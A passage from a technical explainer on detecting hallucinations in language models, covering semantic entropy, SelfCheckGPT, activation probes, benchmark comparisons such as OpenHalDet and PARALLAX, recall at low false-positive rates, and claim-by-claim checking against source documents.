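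Training a model to apply a threshold itself has worked less well. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt, but it didn't respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't seen in training. Adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still broke the rule too often. Moon also cites work from 2026 in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with the option to abstain ended up always abstaining. It is safer to have the model only estimate its confidence and let ordinary software compare the estimate with the threshold, because then raising the threshold can never lead to more answers.

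## Estimating confidence from repeated answers to the same question

When a model has learned a fact well, it usually gives the same answer each time the question is repeated. Otherwise its answers tend to vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned the capital of France and replies "Paris" every time, while one that hasn't might reply "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". An operator can therefore ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning. The methods in this section use the repeated answers to estimate how far to trust an answer, unlike majority voting, which uses them to choose one.

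*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for wrong and arbitrary answers, which are the errors that comparing repeated answers can catch. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib with the same prompt each time, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D).

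### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure disagreement in three steps. First, the software samples answers to the question, ten in their main tests. Second, it groups the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A language model makes these judgements. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Third, it computes the entropy over the groups:

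semantic entropy = −Σ p_g × ln p_g

where p_g is the share of samples in group g. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and seven samples give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1930. The entropy is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten samples, it ranges from zero if all agree to 2.30 if all differ.

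Without the grouping step, the result would be misleading if, for example, ten samples all said that the capital of France is Paris but used four different wordings.

| Ten samples | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in four wordings (4, 3, 2 and 1 samples) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Three answers, each with one wording (7, 2 and 1 samples) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A check that counted wordings would flag the capital of France before the bridge.

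This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. If token probabilities are available, the software can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. Token probabilities can also introduce errors. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2026) note that existing methods are sensitive to fluctuations in these probabilities, and propose adjusting the less stable ones before computing the entropy.

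The original experiment used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple maths problems. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now old, answered in single sentences. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 79.0% across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without grouping averaged 69.1%, a version of P(True) that also showed the model its sampled answers averaged 69.8%, and a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers averaged 68.7%.

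Semantic entropy scores the question rather than the answer a user receives. In the bridge example, it is 0.80 whether the assistant replies 1932 or 1930, although only one of the ten samples supports 1930. An operator who wants to judge the answer itself should also check how many samples agree with it.

### Checking longer texts sentence by sentence

Two versions of a paragraph rarely mean exactly the same thing, so longer texts need a different comparison. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. It generates one main response and N additional responses to the same prompt, then compares every sentence of the main response with each of the additional responses.

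The most accurate version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all the samples, so 3 "yes" answers and 17 "no" answers give a score of 0.85. Another version takes less compute and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. The version that takes the least compute counts how often each word appears across all the responses and scores a sentence by its rarest word, since an invented name may appear only once.

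In the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers drew 20 samples per passage and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall. A random score gets the base rate on this measure, not 50%.

| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences |
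|---|---|---|
| Random score | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| Average token probability | 83.2% | 54.0% |
| Least likely token | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6% | 58.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 92.5% | 66.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no question | 93.4% | 67.1% |

Flagging sentences at random would already score 73.0%, which makes the 93.4% less impressive. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the best version scored 53.2%, against 29.7% for random flagging. Current models make far fewer errors in such passages, so an equally good check would have lower precision today.

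SelfCheckGPT can also penalise true details. If the main response mentions a scientist's doctoral supervisor and most samples omit the supervisor, the yes-or-no version counts those samples against the sentence. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by asking about each fact directly. A language model splits the text into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the software averages the semantic entropy over the six questions.

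The test used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. The method ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if every answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned a common misconception from its training data or makes the same reasoning mistake every time.

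Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors separately. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer when the software always picks the most likely token, and 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as that one. They tested how well several methods told these errors from correct answers, using four models and two sets of questions.

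| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36–54% | 82–92% |
| P(True) | 53–75% | 67–85% |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 75–86% | 86–96% |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 81–93% | 89–98% |

Semantic entropy does poorly on these errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. An AUROC below 50% is also expected. If 90% of right answers are unanimous too, a unanimous error ties with those and looks more certain than the other 10%, which gives an AUROC of 45%.

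Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues run the first model's response through the second model and train a probe on the activations. In one test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on that model scored 82.5%, a probe on the larger Llama scored 87.4%, and the two together scored 87.9%. Most of the gain came from the larger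 model, so an operator might do nearly as well using its probe alone.

Preference training can make the problem worse by reducing the variety of a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one group, so semantic entropy could not rank those answers. The uncertainty of individual tokens still gave an AUROC of 60% on those questions, which is only slightly useful.

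On a subset of 200 questions, Qwen3-14B's repeated answers all fell into one group for 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after it. The rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model. The 40% figure also depends on a crude similarity test that compares pairs of letters and therefore treats "it is safe" and "it is not safe" as much alike. Grouping answers by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, raised the figure to 79%.

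### Questions with several right answers, or none yet

Disagreement among answers doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. A model asked to name a desert animal might give ten different correct answers, which would have the maximum entropy for ten answers, 2.30.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", accepts any of several. The third leaves out so much context that the model ought to ask what the user means. The paper scored 16 methods by how well they chose which answers to discard, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

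Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. When the researchers mixed the single-answer questions with unclear ones, it scored 0.444. Unclear questions cause the opposite mistake from questions with several right answers. Models almost never asked for clarification and tended to repeat one interpretation, which made them look certain. All 16 methods had lower average scores in both cases, and a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

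When repeated answers disagree, the right response depends on the cause. If the model lacks knowledge, the operator can look the answer up or withhold it. If the question is unclear, the assistant should ask the user to clarify. If several answers are right, nothing needs fixing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal for ambiguity helps predict errors, but training its models requires questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

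### Mistakes in grouping

Answers can also differ in precision without contradicting each other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. If six of ten samples gave the date and four gave the year, the entropy would be 0.67, not far below that of the bridge example. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same fault with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", and proposes a method that accounts for such logical relations.

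For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" would then match "1 October 1998". But it would also match "3 May 1998", so a group that starts with "1998" could include two dates that contradict each other.

Longer answers are harder to group because they contain more details that can differ. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If every answer ends up in its own group, discrete semantic entropy gives the same score to every question. The paper proposes measuring how similar each pair of answers is instead of grouping them.

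### Temperature and the number of samples

The amount of disagreement also depends on the sampling temperature. The software divides the model's logits by this number before it picks each token, so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens and a high one gives the others more of a chance. For example, if a model gives one single-token answer a 90% probability and another 10% at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5.

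| Temperature | Probability of the likelier answer | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 13% |

Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found that the details of sampling had little effect on how well the method worked. An operator who changes the temperature should still reset the threshold, because the scores change. A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem of repeated answers. In a test by Liu on 50 questions, with five samples each, all five samples fell into one group for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3 and still did for 38% at 1.5.

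More samples make it easier to notice a rare alternative. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance that this answer never appears is 73% with three samples, 35% with ten and 21% with fifteen. But the returns diminish: SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

### What the extra answers cost

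Semantic entropy typically needs five to ten extra answers per question, and Kossen and colleagues see the added computation as a major obstacle to its use. Grouping ten answers by meaning adds nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions.

Longer texts need much more computation. The SelfCheckGPT passages averaged eight sentences, so the yes-or-no version with 20 samples needs about 160 judgements per passage, on top of generating the samples. The GPT-4 biographies averaged about seven claims, and six questions per claim with three new answers to each requires nearly 130 short answers per biography. Generating many of these at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

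### Predicting the disagreement without sampling

Kossen and colleagues found that a model's activations contain much of the information in semantic entropy. To train a semantic entropy probe, they record the activations from one layer as the model answers a question, then sample ten answers and compute their semantic entropy. They label each entropy as high or low, using the threshold that keeps the values on each side closest to that side's average. They then train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an operator could use any suitable set of questions.

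Once trained, the probe needs only one response. It can also work from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, though slightly less accurately. The probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC of roughly 70% to 95%, depending on the model and task.

The uncertainty probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new kinds of questions, they did better by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. However, the uncertainty probes performed worse than full sampling.

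Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, train a small network to predict the whole spread of likely answers. They draw 32 samples for each of 4,000 training questions and turn each answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The network learns to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, where the answers will lie. It describes them with a mixture of bell curves, q(z), where z is a position in this space of meanings. Its uncertainty score is

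H = −log ∫ q(z)² dz

When the network's predicted answers lie close together, the integral is large and H is low. The formula has an exact solution for bell curves, so the check needs no sampling when it is used.

Phillips and colleagues compared several methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA tests knowledge of trivia, while MMLU consists of academic questions, many of which require reasoning.

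| Method | Samples needed in use | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 | 69.9% | 64.7% |
| Probe trained on correctness | none | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| Semantic entropy probe | none | 75.9% | 62.8% |
| Self-distillation | none | 70.8% | 62.3% |

The new method performs about as well as the measure it is trained to imitate, the spread of the sampled embeddings, but that measure is much weaker than semantic entropy on trivia. The semantic entropy probe comes closer to semantic entropy, and an operator who has correct answers to train on can do better still with an ordinary correctness probe, which beat full sampling on MMLU.

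Unlike the probes, self-distillation can score a particular answer by how well it fits the prediction. It distinguished a model's answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of 90% to 99%. It was far worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (52% to 62%), because a wrong answer is usually still about the right subject.

Both single-pass methods learn from the model's own samples, so a mistake that the model always repeats appears in their training data as a certain answer. Phillips and colleagues suggest that their network may reduce this problem a little, since it learns from many questions and can predict some spread even where the samples for one question all agree. Both methods also need access to the model's activations, so a business that uses a closed model still has to pay for the extra answers.

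## How hallucination detectors compare under equal conditions

The scores in the last two sections come from papers that each chose their own models, questions and labels. A gap of ten points between detectors in different papers may therefore come entirely from these choices. Four studies from 2026 make fairer comparisons by running many detectors on the same responses.

The broadest comparison is OpenHalDet, a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in June. Each model answers each question once, and every detector scores that answer. Detectors that need more information all get the same token probabilities, activations and five extra answers per question. The benchmark includes 16 detectors and 17 datasets, which cover tasks such as trivia, school maths, summaries, programming and tool calls. Its four main models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response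 by comparing it with reference answers, and the researchers left out responses in which the model declined to answer. OpenHalDet counts any wrong response as a hallucination, including a faulty program.

### More access helps only some detectors

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the 17 datasets. For each level of access, it shows the average score of all detectors and the score of the best one.

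| Model | Text only: average | Best | Token probabilities: average | Best | Activations: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.1 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 75.7 |

On every model, the best activation detector scored about 4 to 6 points higher than the best detector of any other kind. Part of that lead may be luck, since there were eight activation detectors and only four or five of each other kind. On average, activation detectors did almost no better than the others, but that average includes both good and bad detectors. On Llama 3.2 3B, a classifier called MIND scored 75.5%, while CCS, which looks for a consistent true-or-false signal without using correctness labels, scored 56.7%.

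The leading activation detectors were all trained on labelled examples, but labels don't guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe, which tracks how activations change between layers, was also trained on them and averaged only about 60%.

Asking the model for a confidence percentage scored an average of 58% on Llama 3.2 3B and 60% to 64% on the other models. Comparing repeated answers did better on both Llama models but took far longer. For 100 examples on the 3B model, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, while most methods that compare repeated answers took more than seven minutes.

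The task mattered at least as much as the detector. No detector reached 70% on one-sentence news summaries for any of the four models. Noisy labels may partly explain this, because a summary faithful to the article can still differ from the reference. MIND scored 92% on tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B, and SAPLMA, the early probe from the section on single responses, scored 93%. On multilingual reading questions with Llama 3.2 3B, a method that combines token probabilities with the similarity of repeated answers scored 80% and beat every activation detector.

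Semantic entropy did badly, averaging 58% to 62%, compared with 79% in the original experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. It scored 71% to 79% on short trivia answers, but only 50% to 55% on one set of school maths problems. The models wrote out their reasoning for those problems, which probably put most solutions in separate groups even when the final answers agreed. Li and colleagues also used five samples instead of ten, and grouped the answers with a different model. Shared settings make a comparison fairer, but they can still suit some methods better than others.

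One scoring rule makes weak detectors look better than they are. If a detector ranks errors below correct answers on the test set, the software reverses its scores, so no AUROC can fall below 50%. A score unrelated to the errors would average about 53% with 200 test examples, half of them wrong, and about 58% with 33 examples. One programming test had only 33 examples for Llama 3.2 3B, and P(True) scored 87% on it, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 97%.

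### How a word-overlap score reaches 98%

A high score can also come from a flaw in the test. In May, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B for all of them and 11 other open models for a few.

They included a baseline that never uses a language model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures how closely the list matches that of the reference answer:

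similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists. The result is 1 if both answers use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Curie" gets 1 and "The chemist Dorothy Hodgkin" gets 0.

This baseline had an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, a popular dataset that pairs correct answers with wrong ones that ChatGPT wrote. The baseline scored 89% on legal questions, 71% on medical ones and 69% on TruthfulQA.

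The baseline is given the correct answer, which no detector has in real use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu object that the usual set-up for these four datasets puts the correct answer in the prompt. A probe can then learn to detect, from the model's activations, whether the response matches that answer. A score of 98% on HaluEval in this set-up does not show that a detector can find errors when the correct answer isn't supplied.

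The score alone doesn't prove that a detector uses the shortcut, so the researchers directly tested their own probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between activations at several layers. It scored 96% on HaluEval in the usual set-up and 62% when the model wrote its own responses.

HaluEval's questions are still useful if the tested model answers them itself. Li and colleagues used the dataset this way, with nearly 2,000 test examples for one of the models. Their best detectors scored between 80% and 87%, which is a more believable estimate of how well detectors work on these questions.

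On HaluBench, where the prompts don't contain the answer, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 91% with Llama 3.3 70B. Across all 12 models they averaged 88%, compared with 56% for SelfCheckGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these two supervised probes are the only consistently reliable methods.

Their results are less clear-cut. On HaluBench, a probe that measures how activations change around the answer scored 97%, and two other probes that use repeated answers scored 87% and 82%. The word-overlap baseline scored 77%, so even in this dataset the wording gives some clues about which answers are hallucinated.

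Probes also did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. DRIFT scored 73% on HaluBench after being trained on HaluEval, but most other combinations scored close to 50%. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so their scores apply to an operator who has labelled examples of the task.

### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

The two studies reach opposite conclusions on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 43% and 57%, about the same as guessing. Their table has one large exception, a probe based on how much activations vary across ten answers, which scored 78%. Li and colleagues report 84% for MIND on Qwen3 14B and 80% for a probe called PRISM on Llama 3.1 8B. PRISM scored 39% in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study.

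A third study helps to explain the gap. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on RAGTruth and three other tasks.

| | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the responses | the tested model | almost certainly other models | the tested model |
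| Source of the labels | GPT-4o-mini | human experts | human annotators |
| Probes trained on labelled errors | yes | yes | no |
| Test size | not reported | about 100 responses | 1,960 prompts |

RAGTruth's human annotators labeled responses from six models, and the dataset came out before Llama 3.3, so the Llama model in the second study was almost certainly processing another model's text. This is probably a minor problem for probes, since Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost only 2 to 4 points on another model's text. It matters more for perplexity, since the tested model didn't choose the words.

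The small test set explains some of the spread but not the whole gap. With about 100 responses, split roughly 31 to 69 between the two labels, a detector that guesses at random would have an AUROC between 38% and 62% in 95% of tests. A probe with a true AUROC of 80% would almost never score as low as DRIFT's 47%. The 400 training responses may have been too few for the probes to learn from, but the average token probability, which needs no training, also did badly in this study. It scored 52%, while perplexity, which ranks responses the same way, scored 62% to 74% in OpenHalDet.

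The labels are therefore the most likely main cause. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if human annotators marked even one phrase as unsupported, and the responses average 194 tokens. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response as a whole. It may have missed small unsupported details and caught mostly larger errors, which are probably easier for detectors to find too.

The third study supports this explanation. It used human labels and a large test set, and ran each response through the model that wrote it. Most groups of methods still did only slightly better than chance. For Llama 2 13B, response length predicted hallucinations better than any of the 46 estimators, with an AUROC of 75%. Of its responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

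Length may also have helped the probes in OpenHalDet, which has no length-only baseline. None of the three studies ran a trained probe on the model that wrote the responses and tested it against a large set of human labels, so how well such probes perform on RAGTruth is unknown.

### Rankings rarely carry over to a new task

Besides RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues used short factual questions, requests for long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where the model should say so. With three models, this made 12 settings. The researchers ranked the estimators in each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

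τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

When the model stayed the same but the task changed, τ averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. This means the rankings of two estimators matched across two tasks only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the task stayed the same but the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long answers (about 86% agreement) and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist. An operator should therefore test detectors on the intended task, even if the test has to use a different model.

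Simple methods often performed well. The probability of the whole response had one of the highest average AUROCs, though its rank among the methods varied a lot between settings. It also ranked responses similarly to two more complicated methods, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. One of those two requires the model to answer repeatedly, so the operator would pay more for a similar ranking.

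Estimators that detect unusual activations were among the worst. Two of them finished in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 settings. The researchers suggest that wrong responses may not look unusual, because the model generates them the same way as correct ones.

### Results for GPT-5.4

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods on GPT-5.4, two other OpenAI models and Llama 3.3 70B. The tests, run in September, used only the text and token probabilities that a customer can get. The table shows AUROC in percent for GPT-5.4.

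| Task | Semantic entropy | Best of the 13 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 50.7 | 72.1 |
| Ambiguous questions | 62.3 | 67.0 |
| Financial summaries | 49.2 | 75.0 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 62.4 | 72.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 48.1 | 74.5 |
| Questions about regulatory filings | 62.0 | 72.5 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 50.0 | 81.2 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on four of the seven tasks because the sampled answers usually fell into a single group. For the financial summaries, this happened on 99% of the questions the models got wrong.

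Part of the problem is that the grouping method compared embeddings, which can be nearly identical for two answers that differ only in a date or an amount. A variant that uses the exact degree of similarity between answers instead of groups raised the score on financial summaries from 49.2% to 75.0%, so the samples did contain useful differences that the grouping had discarded.

Classifiers that combined token probabilities with differences in meaning were the most reliable choice overall. The best of them scored within 5 points of the top method in 20 of 26 combinations of model and task. But these classifiers need labelled examples to train on, and on GPT-5.4, methods that don't need them won or tied on six of the seven tasks.

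These rankings are uncertain because each task had only 30 to 200 questions, and picking the best of 13 methods after the test inflates the winning score. Some of the signal may also not carry over to other tasks. In the reading test, the strongest signal was response length, probably because the correct answers were short phrases.

### Why a fair AUROC can mean few errors caught

An AUROC of 75% summarizes a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all good responses. An operator who can accept only 5% false alarms needs to know the recall at that false-alarm rate.

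We can estimate it by assuming that the scores of good and bad responses follow two bell curves of equal width. With Φ(x) as the share of a standard bell curve below x, and d as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at 5% false positives = Φ(d − 1.645)

Only 5% of good responses score above 1.645. An AUROC of 75% gives a d of 0.95, so this threshold is 0.69 standard deviations above the average bad response, and the detector misses most errors.

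| AUROC | Errors caught at 5% false positives | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 14% | 4% |
| 75% | 24% | 9% |
| 80% | 32% | 13% |
| 90% | 57% | 30% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 75% flags 24 of the wrong responses and misses the other 76. It also flags 45 correct responses, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false.

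Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the estimate can still be close. For the better probe from Obeso and colleagues, which has an AUROC of 90%, the formula predicts a recall of 70% at a 10% false positive rate, and the measured recall was 72%.

Other score patterns give very different results. A detector that scored half of the errors above every good response, but couldn't distinguish the other half from good responses, would have an AUROC of 75% and catch 52.5% of errors at 5% false positives. A second detector that scored half of the good responses below every error, but couldn't distinguish the other half from errors, would also have an AUROC of 75% but catch only 10% of errors at the same false positive rate. The first would be far more useful for blocking errors automatically, though the second could still save work by showing which responses need no review.

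Pawar and colleagues measured recall at false positive rates from 1% to 15%. At 15%, the detectors caught many more errors than at 5% on the finance facts, the reading test and the cheques, but only slightly more on the financial summaries and the regulatory filings.

### What small open models can't show

Three of the four studies used only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B on seven of their datasets, which gives some idea of how results change with model size. The AUROCs here are percentages averaged over those seven datasets, calculated from the published scores. The SelfCheckGPT version compares answers by similarity.

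| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61 | 68 | 71 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 71 | 74 | 67 |
| MIND | 76 | 76 | 80 |

Stated confidence was more useful in the larger models, while comparing repeated answers worked worst on the largest. The second result fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes are errors it repeats every time. But three models from slightly different releases are too few to predict how either method would do on a frontier model.

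Many of these datasets would also be too easy for a frontier model. One of the maths tests had 140 examples, so a model that got 97% of them right would make only four errors, too few to compare detectors. Harder questions would solve that problem but would need more reliable labels, because GPT-4o-mini may miss a much stronger model's subtle mistakes when the reference answer doesn't show whether the response is correct.

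The biggest gap is that none of the four studies tested activation probes, the best detectors on open models, on a closed model. Only the model's developer could run that test. Li and colleagues also note that their benchmark leaves out very long documents and agents that work over many turns, so the high scores on single tool calls may not apply to longer tasks.

An operator can fill part of this gap by labelling responses from its own service. Training a probe may not take many labelled responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples. Measuring recall takes more. If 250 test responses include 25 errors and the detector catches six, the measured recall is 24%, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

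## Checking claims against documents, searches and formal tests

The detectors in the previous section assess a response without using outside sources. If the operator has a document that settles the question, a check can compare the response with it and identify any statement the document doesn't support. This can also catch a mistake the model makes every time, because the evidence comes from outside the model.

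### An answer with four claims

Suppose the hotel chain's assistant works from a guest guide, and a user asks about one of the hotels. The assistant replies: "The Harbour Hotel is in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal. It serves breakfast from 7 a.m., and you can cancel for free until 24 hours before arrival."

The software first splits the reply into claims with one fact each. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "it" with the hotel's name. Next it searches the guide for the passage most likely to confirm or refute the claim, and a checker compares the claim with that passage.

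| Claim | Closest passage in the guide | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Hotel is in Lisbon. | "Harbour Hotel, Lisbon" | supported |
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | none | absent |
| The Harbour Hotel serves breakfast from 7 a.m. | "Breakfast: 7 to 10 a.m." | supported |
| Guests of the Harbour Hotel can cancel for free until 24 hours before arrival. | "Free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival" | contradicted |

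The second claim is true, but the guide doesn't contain it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts such statements as hallucinations because models often get details wrong when they add them from memory. It also tags the ones that may be true, so other researchers can treat them differently. A hotel would probably accept this claim, but a hospital might want its assistant to state only what the patient's record contains.

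Many checkers have only two labels, supported and unsupported, and would label both the capital of Portugal and the wrong deadline as unsupported. The usual summary score, the share of claims with support (here 50%), also counts the two claims the same way. An operator who wants to block contradictions but tolerate harmless additions needs a checker with all three labels.

### Mistakes in splitting

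A short sentence can contain several facts. In an example from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a sentence in an interview summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the interview, the expert accepted that airlines can't control the weather and disagreed only about labour, so one of the four, that experts disagree about the weather, is unsupported.

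The splitting step can add errors. If it turns "breakfast is free if you book directly" into "breakfast is free", the checker will reject a claim that the assistant never made. It is worse when splitting hides an error in the response. A language model that splits the text may correct "24 hours" to "48 hours", and the checker then approves the corrected claim while the user sees the wrong one. HallDetect, the checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), avoids this by copying claims word for word.

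Exact copying makes it harder to produce claims that stand alone, since "it serves breakfast from 7 a.m." can't be checked without the hotel's name. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model select the checkable part of a sentence, make it stand alone, identify how its parts relate, and then split it. If the context isn't enough to make a sentence stand alone, the model reports this instead of guessing.

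Some sentences don't make claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that systems treating every sentence as checkable will penalise examples and hypotheticals, such as "suppose you arrive on a Friday".

Splitting a single sentence into smaller claims does little for accuracy. Tang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and doubled the cost, while it lowered their own checker's score by 1.4 points. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with ten newer models, and none of their scores changed by more than about half a point.

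Splitting still helps locate errors and often helps find evidence. *SUCEA* (2025) gives the example of a claim about James VI's age when he became king of Scotland. Checking it requires knowing who he was, when he was born and when he took the throne, and a single search may not find all of this.

### Three kinds of checker

An entailment classifier is a small model that reads a source text and a claim and estimates whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Developers traditionally trained them on pairs of short sentences written by people. The classifiers often fail when the evidence is spread over several sentences.

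Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to fix this with better training data. They split a claim into facts and, for each fact, had GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when combined. For "the hotel opened in 1994", the pair might be "the hotel opened in the year the old station closed" and "the old station closed in 1994". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and a second version with one sentence left out. The two documents look nearly the same, but only the first supports the claim, so the checker has to learn to combine sentences.

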